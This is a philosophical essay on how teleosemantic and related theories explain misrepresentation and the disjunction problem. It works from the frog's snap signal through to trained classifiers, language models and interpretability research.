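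Having too many contents is different from having none. On one reading of Fodor's theory, the thought of jade has no content because neither mineral meets the condition. The frog's signal has too many contents, because the look of the prey and its value as food both help to explain why snapping survived.

Neander describes an order among the candidates. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to get food. Manolo Martínez points out that moving along this series trades one advantage for another. For example, suppose that 100 snap signals occur in response to 60 healthy flies, 10 poisonous ones and 30 pellets. A healthy fly is worth 1 unit to the frog, a poisonous one is worth −2, and a pellet is worth 0.

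| Candidate content | Signals of which it is true | Average benefit when it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Small, dark, moving thing | 100 | 0.40 |
| Fly | 70 | 0.57 |
| Frog food | 60 | 1.00 |

Of the candidate contents, "small, dark, moving thing" is true most often, but "frog food" is worth most to the frog when it is true.

In the 2021 article, Bergman takes disagreement among philosophers as a reason to accept that the signal has more than one content. They disagree about how to pick out the right content and about which content a good theory *ought* to pick out, so they have no agreed result to test their theories against. Intuitions can't provide one because they conflict, and considering what content is for doesn't help because its different jobs favour different candidates. Bergman, developing an argument that Papineau sketched in 1998, concludes that the best explanation of the disagreement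 is that there is no single right answer. The disagreement has limits, since nobody thinks that the frog represents distant helicopters, and the proposals fall within the range that teleosemantics predicts.

Those limits matter because some kinds of indeterminacy would eliminate meaning altogether. Saul Kripke considered the idea that people mean something by a word because they intend to go on using it as before. But any new use resembles the old ones in some respect, just as many different curves pass through the same few points, so this idea rules nothing out and there would be no such thing as meaning. An indeterminate snap signal is much less serious. Bergman imagines a talking frog that hears a sentence whose meaning is indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there", and the frog could still act on it.

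### The work that content has to do

By 2024 Bergman had worked out how to judge whether a theory's indeterminacy is acceptable. The theory should pass the same tests as any other theory of content, and he gives two. *Theoretical adequacy* requires contents to play their three roles, which concern error, behaviour and information. *Extensional adequacy* requires the theory to account for the contents that people ascribe before they have any theory.

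Misrepresentation seems to be the hardest thing to explain if content is indeterminate. Bergman proposes that each candidate content sets its own standard of correctness. A pellet meets the standard set by "small, dark, moving thing" but fails those set by "fly" and "frog food", so the signal is correct in one respect and incorrect in two others. An obvious objection is that nothing can be true in one respect and false in another. Bergman replies that correctness may not be the same as truth, at least for states that are unlike sentences. If one state can have several contents, each content can be plainly true or false while the state is only partly correct. He admits that this leaves something to explain, since we normally call things true by uttering a sentence, as if the sentence picked out a single content.

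The other two jobs are easier. The snap signal makes both a fly and a speck more likely, and snapping makes sense when either is present, since specks in the frog's habitat are usually insects. The candidates complement one another, whereas the signal could not have made both "there is an insect" and "there is no insect" more likely. Bergman even suggests that the whole profile does these jobs better than any single content, especially if each candidate comes with figures for how well it does them, like those in the table above.

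On extensional adequacy, Bergman argues that a theory that allows both "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" as contents can explain why some people ascribe one and some the other, while a theory that allows only one implies that one group is mistaken. But the basic version of teleosemantics also allows "there is a certain image on my retina", which almost nobody finds plausible. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this content or tighten the theory to exclude it.

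Indeterminacy is harder to accept in human thoughts, because people agree about what they mean. If a theory implied that the belief that there is food in the fridge also had several other contents, that would count against the theory. Martínez has argued that teleosemantics has this problem with beliefs that nobody could successfully act on, such as the belief that there was food in the volcano Pinatubo while it was erupting. Past successes with nearby food fit many rules that assign the same contents to beliefs about the kitchen but different contents to beliefs about the volcano. Bergman is more optimistic but doesn't give his reasons, so his defence of indeterminacy is strongest for frogs.

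### Why vagueness is probably different

In 2021 Bergman defended indeterminacy by comparing it to vagueness. People communicate well with vague words, so a signal with a limited range of contents could be useful too. In the 2024 article, Bergman concludes that vagueness and indeterminacy are probably different phenomena.

If "tall" were indeterminate in his sense, its candidates would be "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm", "at least 180.1 cm" and so on. This closely resembles supervaluationism and has the same difficulty, because the list must start and stop somewhere. Giving the word several lists doesn't help. If "tall" met the conditions for every content on the list {P, Q} and every content on the list {Q, R}, it would meet the conditions for P, Q and R, so the two lists would merge into one, which would again have sharp ends.

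Millikan explains vague words without listing exact contents for them. On her view, a word like "tall" stays in use because applying it to things close enough to some central case helps people coordinate. How close is close enough varies by occasion, and the word's history contains no cut-off, so it is unclear whether "tall" meets the condition for meaning "at least 180.0 cm". The snap signal, by contrast, clearly meets both the condition for meaning "fly" and the condition for meaning "small, dark, moving thing".

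One vehicle can be both vague and indeterminate. "Small" has no exact limit, so a medium-sized moth might be a borderline case of a small, dark, moving thing. A pellet is definitely small, dark and moving, and definitely not a fly or food, so it isn't a borderline case for any of the three candidates.

### Twelve verdicts on the frog

Most philosophers still regard indeterminacy as a defect in a theory. Artiga counts it among the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content and develops a version of teleosemantics to remove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske had a similar worry about his bacteria example. The worry is that philosophers turned to functions to explain when a state is false, but a theory that makes the same response to a pellet both true and false seems to leave that unexplained.

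Bergman's argument from disagreement doesn't fully answer this. Philosophers disagree about many questions that have answers, and the lack of a neutral way to settle this dispute today doesn't show that it has no answer. But his opponents also need to show that an indeterminate theory explains no errors, and a table of the frog's responses shows that it can explain some. In the table, "frog food" means something that would nourish a frog, and the electrode sets off the signal when nothing is moving in front of the frog.

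| Cause of the snap signal | "Fly" | "Frog food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy fly | True | True | True |
| Poisonous fly | True | False | True |
| Pellet | False | False | True |
| Electrode | False | False | False |

If all three candidate contents remain in place, a signal is definitely an error only when it is false under every candidate, as in the electrode case. The signal for a healthy fly is definitely correct, and in the two middle rows the answer depends on the candidate. In the earlier run of 100 signals, 60 would be definitely correct, none definitely wrong, and 40 would depend on the candidate. If a healthy fly happened to cross the right spot just as the electrode triggered the signal, the signal would be true under all three candidates by luck, because they concern what is present and not what caused the signal.

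The same rule applies to R. If its candidate contents are "horse" and "horse or cow at dusk", it is indeterminate whether R's response to a cow at dusk is an error, but its response to a haystack is definitely one. So indeterminate content still allows errors, though fewer of them.

Whether an error is settled depends on which candidate contents are on the list. Adding a candidate can remove settled errors but can't create them. If a theorist admitted "there is activity in the optic nerve", an electrode placed in that nerve would make the signal true on one reading. Bergman picks a future date and considers the content "an insect before that date or a pellet after it". All past successes with insects fit this content, so it seems to be a candidate too. He thinks that a theorist may exclude it by requiring present cases to resemble past ones in a natural way, but he accepts that nobody has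 fully explained what makes a resemblance natural. Without some such restriction, a disjunction wide enough to cover the electrode could join the list, and no error would be settled. A theorist who accepts indeterminacy therefore still has to exclude the unwanted disjunctions to solve the disjunction problem.

### Wrong in the same way every time

A healthy fly makes the snap signal true under every candidate content, because the candidates all come from past successes with such flies. Mendelovici objects to this guarantee because she thinks a state could be wrong every time, even in the conditions where it works best.

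Mendelovici calls this *reliable misrepresentation*. A state reliably misrepresents a property if it represents things as having the property, most or all of those things lack it, and the state would misrepresent them in the same way again in the same circumstances. She compares it to a school test that gives a pupil much the same score every time but doesn't measure what it should. An illusion is different because it is a side effect of a system that usually represents things correctly. A theory can solve the disjunction problem by allowing for *occasional* error, but that isn't enough to account for reliable misrepresentation.

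A representational state can be useful without ever being true. Suppose that nothing is really sweet or bitter, but some foods contain sugar, others contain compounds that are often toxic, and people experience the two groups differently. The experiences would be false, but they would still lead people towards sugar and away from poison, because this only requires the experiences to differ in a regular way.

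Mendelovici argues that *tracking theories*, on which a state represents what it detects or correlates with in some favoured conditions, cannot easily allow for this. On a teleological theory, the ancestors of a creature with such a state were probably in the same position. The property that the state really tracked explains their success, so the state represents that property and is true. The exception would be if the world had changed since then. For example, our ancestors might have lived among coloured things that have since lost their colours, so that our colour experiences are now false. Even then, the experiences would still be useful because they track the way surfaces reflect light, and in our descendants they would come to represent that instead.

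Mendelovici thinks Fodor's theory does no better. If nothing is coloured, the actual world is the nearest possible world in which colours don't cause colour experiences. But the reflecting properties of surfaces do cause these experiences in the actual world, so the link between those properties and the experiences doesn't depend on any link from colours. Fodor could say that a law connects colours with the experiences even though no colours exist. Mendelovici finds this contrived, because a link that never operates would have to be even stronger than one that operates every day.

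She thinks this matters mainly because we shouldn't be able to learn what the rest of the world is like from a theory of representation. For example, a tracking theory shouldn't let us conclude that some things, such as tomatoes, are red just because we have useful experiences of red. We would need to examine the things themselves.

One reply is that a tracking theory need only be true in the actual world, which leaves reliable misrepresentation possible in other worlds. Mendelovici answers that creatures in those worlds would meet all the theory's conditions for representing one thing but would represent something else. The conditions would then be insufficient for representation, and it would be unclear in what sense they were a theory of it.

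A tracking theorist can also deny that the supposed cases are real, for example by arguing that colour experiences represent the way surfaces reflect light and are usually right. Mendelovici responds that introspection, behaviour and data about the brain are evidence of what a state represents, as well as what it tracks. In her example, people can find a dictionary in a dark room by its weight, which shows that their experience of heaviness is reliable, but they may also infer that the book would be hard to lift on the moon. She suggests that the experience wrongly represents heaviness as belonging to the book alone, when it depends on the pull of the earth.

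That explanation is possible, but it isn't the only one. The experience might correctly represent the pull on the book here, and the mistake might be to assume that the pull is the same everywhere. Mendelovici allows for other explanations and claims only that a theory of content shouldn't exclude hers in advance. This seems reasonable for people, who can report what their experiences are like. We have no such reports from a frog, and its snapping fits several contents equally well, so we have much less evidence that might distinguish what its signal represents from what it tracks.

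### Content and the purposes of an explanation

In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan calls the search for the frog's one correct content "something of a fool's errand". She thinks researchers assign such contents partly to suit their explanations, and she distinguishes two kinds of content to show how.

The *mathematical content* of a state is its place in a calculation. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image, smooths it, and works out where it changes sharply. Marr describes this stage as computing a particular mathematical function, and the description would still fit if the same mechanism were in an ear or in a brain in a vat. *Cognitive content* concerns things in the world. A vision scientist may say that a state represents an edge, to explain how an animal sees its surroundings. Egan treats cognitive content as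 an *intentional gloss*, a way of connecting the calculation with the ability that needs explaining. Noam Chomsky goes further and denies that such content explains anything in the science of the mind, but Egan thinks the gloss has a real use.

In a thought experiment, Egan puts an identical mechanism on another planet, where light behaves differently. There its states correlate with shadows instead of edges, but they still help the creature to see. A textbook for both planets could say that the states represent "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. Egan thinks "edgedow" is no less natural than "edge", but readers on Earth would find the book tiresome. If she is right, the choice between a narrow content and a wider one that includes the unwanted cause can depend on which is easier to explain to an audience. The same seems to apply to "horse" and "horse or cow at dusk".

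Error then depends on the task. In dim light, a shadow may trigger the state that a scientist calls an edge detector. The mechanism has computed its usual function, but this time the result doesn't help the animal see what is there. Similarly, R's response to the cow is a mistake if we are explaining how someone recognises horses, but may not be one if we are explaining how they find shelter from the wind. Some errors, however, don't depend on the task. A broken adding machine that gives 5 for 2 + 2 has got its mathematical content wrong.

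Terence Horgan and George Graham argue instead that conscious experiences have determinate contents, and that these fix the contents of all a person's unconscious states, because only one overall assignment of contents will make rational sense of all the states together. Egan replies that researchers don't ascribe content this way. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel studied how a desert ant foraged and where it went wrong, and on that basis held that it represented its current position. Whether the ant was conscious played no part. Egan also points out that a computer with no experiences can have the same mathematical content as a brain.

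Neander's appeal to the science of perception causes more difficulty for Egan. The claim that the brain represents surfaces before hidden properties seems to be a factual claim about the order of events in the brain rather than a choice about presentation. Egan could answer that the order of the calculations is a fact, but that calling one of them a representation of surfaces is still part of the gloss.

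If the frog's signal has its content partly because of what scientists want to explain, their wish to explain it must already be about something. That wish can't get its content in the same way without starting a regress. Egan says that a theory of how minds represent mustn't begin by positing states that already represent in their own right. That is a good reason to keep such states out of the theory, but it doesn't explain where the scientists' thoughts get their content.

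Bergman adopts part of her view. He suggests that researchers may well choose "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing" according to what they are explaining, but only from a range that the frog's history has already fixed. A biologist could then call the snap at a pellet a mistake in an article about feeding and a success in one about vision, but the snap caused by the electrode would be a mistake in both.

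## What fixes the content of a trained network's internal states?

The frog case is difficult partly because nobody can observe the frog's evolutionary past. An artificial neural network's internal states are also shaped by its past, which is its training, but engineers can record every step of training and repeat it with different examples. This makes networks a good test for theories on which a state's history fixes its content.

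Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a neural network as layers of connected nodes, in which each connection has a number called its *weight*. A node multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome, its *activation*, to the next layer. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, the *activation vector*, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per node. Researchers usually look for a network's vehicles among the directions in this space and call such a direction a *feature*. During training, an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the *loss*, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

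### Explaining success

In 2018 the philosopher Nicholas Shea published a theory, *varitel semantics*, that covers learned states as well as evolved ones. Shea starts with what a system achieves and looks for the facts about its internal states that explain the achievement. The achievements that count are the system's *task functions*, outcomes that meet two conditions.

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
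2. Some process has stabilised the outcome. Natural selection can do this, as can learning from feedback, or the outcome's own contribution to keeping the organism going. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation.

Shea argues that, at least in many central cases in cognitive science, task functions determine which behaviour counts as successful, and so which behaviour correct representation should explain. A computer that runs a network also warms the room, but this is not one of its task functions, because nothing has stabilised that outcome and nobody designed the computer for it. On his view, a state's content is the correlational information that explains how the system performs its task functions. In some cases a match between two structures, like the match between a map and a town, explains this instead.

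Any state correlates with many conditions, so the theory needs a way to choose among them. Shea gives the example of a rat that sets off for food from a certain place. One of its internal states correlates with being at that place, but also with being somewhere from which landmarks appear at certain angles to one another. The rat reaches the food efficiently because of where it is. The angles could help explain this only with the added premise that they make it likely that the rat is in that place. Shea therefore says that only the place belongs in an *unmediated* explanation of why the behaviour became stable, so the state represents the place. Millikan has a similar reason for saying that the frog's signal is about food, although Shea applies it to learning as well.

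Feedback plays the same role in training that food played in the frog's evolution, since a pattern of weights persists because of what it led to earlier. Landau and Keren (2026) report in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman would have no settled contents, but thinks he would acquire some by learning from feedback. A network likewise needs no ancestors for its states to acquire content through training.

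### A classifier trained on horses in daylight

Suppose that engineers train a classifier to sort photographs into "horse" and "not horse". The training photographs show horses, cows and empty fields, all in daylight, and people have labelled each one. A real classifier takes in pixels and has many layers, but a single node with two inputs is enough to show what happens. One input is 1 if the photograph contains a large four-legged outline, and the other is 1 if it contains the black-and-white patches of a cow's coat. After training, the weight is 6 for the outline and −8 for the patches, and the node adds a constant of −3. It converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

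p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This activation is R, and the classifier outputs "horse" when R is above 0.5.

| Photograph | Outline | Patches | z | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse in daylight | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Cow in daylight | 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.01 |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Cow at dusk | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 |

The training set contained nothing like the last photograph. The cow's patches don't show in poor light, so it produces the same inputs and the same value of R as a horse.

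Correlations in the training data can't establish whether this is an error. Every training photograph was taken in daylight, so the photographs that fit "horse" were the same ones that fit "horse or cow at dusk" and "horse in daylight". R distinguished those photographs from the rest, which is equally consistent with all three contents.

The loss gives a reason to choose between them. A common formula sets the loss at −ln p for a photograph labeled "horse" and −ln(1 − p) for one labeled "not horse". The loss for the horse in daylight is 0.05. If the training set had included the cow at dusk, labeled "not horse", the loss for that photograph would have been 3.05. Each photograph changes the outline's weight in proportion to the gap between R and the desired value (1 for a horse, 0 for anything else). The gap for the horse is 0.05, and the photograph raises the weight. The gap for the cow would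 have been 0.95, so its photograph would have lowered the weight by about 20 times as much.

On Shea's theory, the classifier's task function is to output "horse" for photographs of horses, because it does so across many different photographs and feedback has stabilised the outcome. R's correlation with horses explains this success, and cows at dusk contributed nothing to it. R therefore means "horse", so its response to the cow is false.

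### Does Fodor's objection return?

Fodor's objection to Dretske's learning period was that a cow at dusk would have triggered R during the lessons if one had walked by. Likewise, a photograph of such a cow on the last day of training would have given R a value of 0.95. But the objection worked against Dretske because his theory required R to be a perfect sign of horses during learning, whereas Shea requires only a correlation that explains success.

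His theory even allows for cows at dusk in the training set. Suppose that the set contains 500 horses and 20 cows at dusk, all correctly labelled. The node can't tell them apart, because they produce the same inputs. Training settles where the upward and downward changes balance:

500(1 − p) = 20p, so p = 500/520 ≈ 0.96.

R still responds strongly to cows at dusk, although training has penalized this response every time. The response persists because it helped with horses, despite the penalties for cows, so "horse" explains why it persists and "horse or cow at dusk" doesn't.

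Fodor also complained that there is no principled way to say when learning ends. This objection has less force for trained networks, because engineers stop adjusting the weights at a definite moment. If they later resume training with new examples, Shea's theory implies that the content can change, and engineers could tell from the record when the new feedback began.

A version of the objection returns when we consider how the photographs were labelled. The calculation of the cow's loss assumed the label "not horse". A photographer who noted the species in the field would have given that label, but someone labelling the photograph in an office might well have written "horse", and training would then have strengthened R's response to the cow. With office labels, the feedback depends on what *looks* like a horse to the labeller. Whether the animal was a horse matters only because it affects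 how the photograph looks, so by Shea's own reasoning R might mean "looks like a horse to people", which could be true of the cow.

Dretske faced a similar difficulty with the teacher, whose intention to teach "horse" seemed to give the pupil's internal state its content. A theorist can describe a label without semantic words, as a mark that the algorithm compares with the output, but the labeller's concept of a horse explains why each input got the mark it did.

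The photographs determine which correlations training can exploit, while the loss and the labels determine which outputs training strengthens. Shea accepts design as an alternative to stabilisation, so the designer's intention can supply a task function directly. If the engineers meant the classifier to find horses at any hour, outputting "horse" for the cow is a failure, regardless of how the office would have labelled it. If they had mistakenly labelled every mule in the training set "horse", design would favour "horse" and feedback would favour "horse or mule". R might then have both candidate contents, and a response to a mule would be false on the first and true on the second.

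The name "horse detector" for R, by contrast, is an intended label for an internal state. Engineers often add such names after training, when the weights are already set.

### Can a language model be wrong about horses?

A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. Engineers first *pre-train* it on a very large collection of text, using a loss that depends only on how well it predicts the next token. They then *fine-tune* it, usually on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of alternative answers. A model that takes in only text never receives even a photograph of a horse, so it is unclear how any of its states could be about horses, and so how they could misrepresent them.

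Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, recounts a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised to support this doubt. A clever octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between two desert islands and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and sends plausible replies to one islander. The islander uses "coconut" to talk about coconuts, but the octopus has never encountered one and seems to have no way to connect the signal with the fruit.

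Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models escape this predicament. They combine two conditions that most theories of content share. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet. People write about the world they live in, so text carries information about it, and a model trained on text inherits an indirect connection to the world. Most people can think about enriched uranium even though they are connected to it only through what others have said or written.

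The function is harder to establish, because pre-training rewards only the prediction of tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a model's *proximate* function and argue that it may also have *ultimate* functions, such as producing true text. Their clearest argument concerns a hypothetical case of fine-tuning in which judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the others less so. States that carry information about horses help to produce accurate answers about horses, and training keeps them for that reason. On this account, such a state is in error when it fails to match the facts about horses. A model can make many such errors and still have states about horses, because a state's content depends on its function, regardless of how often it fulfils that function.

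Grindrod objects to this in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), arguing that fine-tuning only slightly adjusts a model that pre-training has already made impressive, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether the model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what a system can do is a separate matter from whether its states have content. Simple organisms can have states with content, and a complex system can produce impressive outputs without having such states.

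The reply seems sound, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that it has a strange consequence. They imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but by luck has the same weights as a fine-tuned one. In their view, states that get their content from fine-tuning in the fine-tuned model would lack that content in the other. If both models output the same falsehood about horses, a state in the fine-tuned model might be wrong while its exact duplicate in the other was not about horses at all. They also treat a "Swamp LLM", which has had no training and has the right weights by pure chance, as most teleosemantic theorists treat Swampman.

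### Pieces on a board

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. Text can describe the same situation in many ways, so a network that tracks situations can predict text with fewer weights than one that memorises sentences. Training therefore favours states that track whatever produced the text. Millière and Buckner make a related point about the claim that language models only predict tokens. They argue that it commits the *redescription fallacy* of mistaking the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does.

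The main evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without describing the board or the rules. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to read off whether each square was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind*, report that the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. In a later experiment, Neel Nanda and colleagues changed the activations for one square from "yours" to "mine", and the moves that the network predicted changed to suit the altered board. This second result is important because a probe can find information that a network never uses. (Harding has proposed criteria for telling the difference.)

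If these states represent the board, an error is easy to describe. The state for a square indicates "mine" when the disc on it belongs to the other player. But it is less clear whether the experiments show that the states represent the board. In a correct record of a game, the moves fix the position, so a square is black exactly when the list of moves is one that ends with that square black. The states therefore correlate equally well with both conditions.

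Othello-GPT's internal states could represent the actual board or the game as written, and these differ only when the record is wrong. Suppose a clerk writes down D3 when the player moved to C4, and the network's states match the position that follows from D3. The states are then false of the actual board but true of the game as written. Shea's preference for unmediated explanations seems to favour the game as written, since the training rewarded predictions about the written record. If so, Othello-GPT is evidence that a network can represent more than the order of tokens, but weaker evidence that it represents anything outside the text.

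Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states have functions concerning the world, because its training rewarded only matching images with captions. This raises a similar difficulty for the horse classifier, which also learned only to match images with words that people had supplied. It raises one for fine-tuning too, since the judges look for accuracy but the algorithm receives only a record of which answers they preferred. If matching captions isn't enough to make a state about the world, it is hard to see why matching people's preferences should be.

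### The world or people's beliefs about it?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presses this objection. It accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument but questions whether language models have the right history of selection. It concludes that the states of a pre-trained model represent *co-occurrence statistics*, facts about which words appear together. Fine-tuning then redirects the states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of outputs.

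Pre-training and fine-tuning allow for different errors. A state in a pre-trained model is wrong if it indicates that two words go together when they rarely do, while a state in a fine-tuned model is wrong if it fails to match what people believe. People's being mistaken about the world does not by itself make either kind of state wrong.

Cojocariu (2026) takes a similar view of fine-tuning in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. Teleosemantics was developed for animals that had to eat and escape danger, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. Any connection to the world in a model's selection history therefore comes secondhand from the human raters.

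Suppose nearly everyone, including the raters, believes that horses sleep only standing up (in fact they also lie down). A rater told to reward accuracy will prefer the false answer, and training will strengthen whatever states produce it. The rater's beliefs explain this preference directly, while the facts about horses explain it only where they have influenced those beliefs. By the reasoning Shea applied to the rat, the fine-tuned states are about beliefs.

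This reasoning may go too far. If the rat's food comes from an experimenter who drops it into the maze when she sees the rat reach the right place, the reward depends directly on what she believes. But few people would say that the rat represents the experimenter's beliefs rather than its own location. Coelho Mollo and Millière could add that the raters' beliefs are about horses, so states that depend on those beliefs may be about horses too. They distinguish how a state came to have content, which may involve other people, from whether it has any.

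The two cases differ in how often the beliefs behind the rewards are false. The experimenter is rarely wrong about the rat's location, so the location explains nearly all the rewards. On subjects the raters know well, the facts also explain nearly all the rewards, and the case that the model's states are about the world is strong. But the facts explain very little on subjects where most people share a mistake, so perhaps no single answer holds for a whole model. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to the areas in which fine-tuning has emphasised accuracy.

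*Do LLMs Really Represent the World* also argues that, at least where understanding is concerned, a model can be competent at things that matter in the world without having states about the world. If that is right, a model's many correct answers about horses don't show that its states are about horses.

### Functions that come from use

Both sides of this dispute look for functions in a model's training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 paper, looks instead at what people use the model for. An AI system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training rewarded only token prediction.

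Engineers seldom have intentions about a network's internal states because they don't know what most of those states do. The proposal therefore defines a component's function by its contribution to the function of the whole system. If a component helps the system do G by doing F, then F is its deployment function. Its example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, so the minerals' function was to resist fractures. Similarly, if a state helps a chatbot give correct answers by carrying information about horses, its function is to carry that information, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

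The argument for preferring deployment functions is that they suit the researchers who study networks. These researchers mostly want to predict and prevent failures in a system's current use, and its training history may be a poor guide to those failures. The proposal also makes no reference to training, so a Swamp LLM's internal states would presumably have content as soon as someone put it to use.

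This proposal applies easily to the horse classifier. If a breeder uses the classifier to find horses at any hour, R's response to a cow at dusk is an error. If a farmer installs a copy beside a road to warn of any large animal after dark, the same response helps with the farmer's task, so R may be correct there, even though the weights are identical. But when two people use one copy for different purposes, R seems to have two contents at once. The proposal also relies on people's intentions, which already have content, so it can't explain how content arises in the first place. It may not need to if it is meant to cover only artefacts.

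The philosopher Rosa Cao describes another way to define function without appealing to history. On this *synchronic* proposal, a trait's function is what the present environment puts it under selection pressure to do. The idea extends to systems that learn. During training, the loss and the examples would supply the pressure, and an error would be a response that they push the network away from. The proposal is harder to apply to a classifier whose weights no longer change. One could ask what further training would favour, but the answer depends on which photographs and labels one imagines adding.

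These views imply different verdicts on the chatbot whose answer is that horses sleep only standing up. In the table, the state in question is whichever internal state leads to that answer.

| View | What the state is about | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | How horses sleep | Error |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, before fine-tuning | Which words occur together | Correct, if "horse", "sleep" and "standing" usually do |
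| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, after fine-tuning | What people believe about horses | Correct |
| Deployment functions, in a chatbot for factual questions | How horses sleep | Error |
| Deployment functions, in a chatbot for studying popular beliefs | What people believe about horses | Correct |

In a 2026 summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that models' states have contents that match no human concept, because models learn under conditions so unlike ours. An apparent error about horses might then be a correct response to a category for which people have no word. This would make the disjunction problem more pressing, since theorists could no longer dismiss a content just for sounding strange. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière consider traditional worries about the determinacy of content misguided once we treat theories of content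 as scientific explanations.

### When structures match

Williams considers the other kind of relation Shea allows. A *structural correspondence* pairs internal states with things outside the system so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. For example, each *place cell* in a rat's hippocampus responds to a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together. In some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

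Researchers have found similar matches inside language models. Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in three models with a standard chart of how alike colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in activation space along which events lay roughly in chronological order.

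Williams warns that such a match isn't enough for representation, because structural correspondences are extremely common. A match may be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with something else. For instance, words for similar colours presumably occur in similar sentences, so the activations might correspond to patterns in text, and to colours only because text does. The system must also *exploit* the correspondence, meaning that it must explain how the system succeeds at some task. Williams takes seriously the possibility that some language models meet this condition for things outside text, but thinks that their confinement to text makes it hard to identify the right kind of task.

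On this view, an error is a mismatch between a network's internal states and what they represent. Suppose a model uses positions along a line to answer questions about which of two events came first, and it places the Battle of Waterloo before the storming of the Bastille. That order is wrong, so the model's answer will be wrong too.

Something like the disjunction problem arises here. Four events can be paired with four positions in 24 ways, and one of these always puts the events in the right order. If the theorist may choose the pairing that fits best, the position that the word "Waterloo" produces represents the fall of the Bastille, and the error disappears. So something other than the match must connect each position with its event, such as which word produces the position or how the model uses it in its answers.

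### When models resemble one another

Some researchers have compared models with each other instead of with the world. Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* in 2024, after finding that larger and better models tend to have more similar activations, even when one handles images and the other text. They suggested that the models are converging because all of them approximate the same reality. If so, agreement between models might seem to be evidence of what their states represent.

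Landau and Keren argue that measuring how well two models align can't solve the disjunction problem. The method compares the models' *kernels*, tables of how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs. Two models align if the pairs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. The calculation doesn't take into account what the activations are about or whether any of them is a mistake.

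Suppose engineers train one classifier to find horses and another to find "horses, or cows that are out at dusk", which a farm might want to bring in for the night. Both respond strongly to horses and to cows at dusk, and weakly to cows in daylight. Their kernels could be exactly the same. Yet on Shea's theory, R means "horse" in the first classifier and "horse or cow at dusk" in the second, because different successes stabilised it. A strong response to a cow at dusk is therefore an error in the first classifier but correct in the second.

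The alignment may also be partly an illusion. Landau and Keren report a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proves that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and any property of interest grows with the model's size. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, but more modest, local ones remained, so they called their view "Aristotelian" instead of "Platonic".

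The more features a network has, the more likely it is that one of them will match a category by chance. Suppose that each of ten photographs either shows a horse or doesn't, and that each feature in a network is on or off at random for each photograph, with equal probability. The chance that a given feature matches the horses perfectly is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In a network with 100 such features, the chance that at least one matches is about 9 per cent. With 10,000 features it is over 99.9 per cent, and about ten will match on average. A researcher who searched that network for a "horse feature" would almost certainly find one, although none of the features had anything to do with horses.

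More photographs would eliminate most of these accidental matches but wouldn't distinguish the two classifiers. Landau and Keren recommend studying which other components of a model use a state, and how the state contributes to success or failure at a particular task.

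## Can researchers test whether a network's internal state misrepresents?

Theories of content classify the same response differently, but they don't specify an experiment to test whether it is a misrepresentation. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, mostly look for correlations. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, John and Steve argue that this leaves the field facing the disjunction problem. Steve's example is a neural state that occurs in response to pictures of the actress Halle Berry. If the state also occurs in response to a picture of an impersonator, most people would say it represents the impersonator as Halle Berry. But it carries the same kind of information about both women, so correlation alone can't identify the second response as an error.

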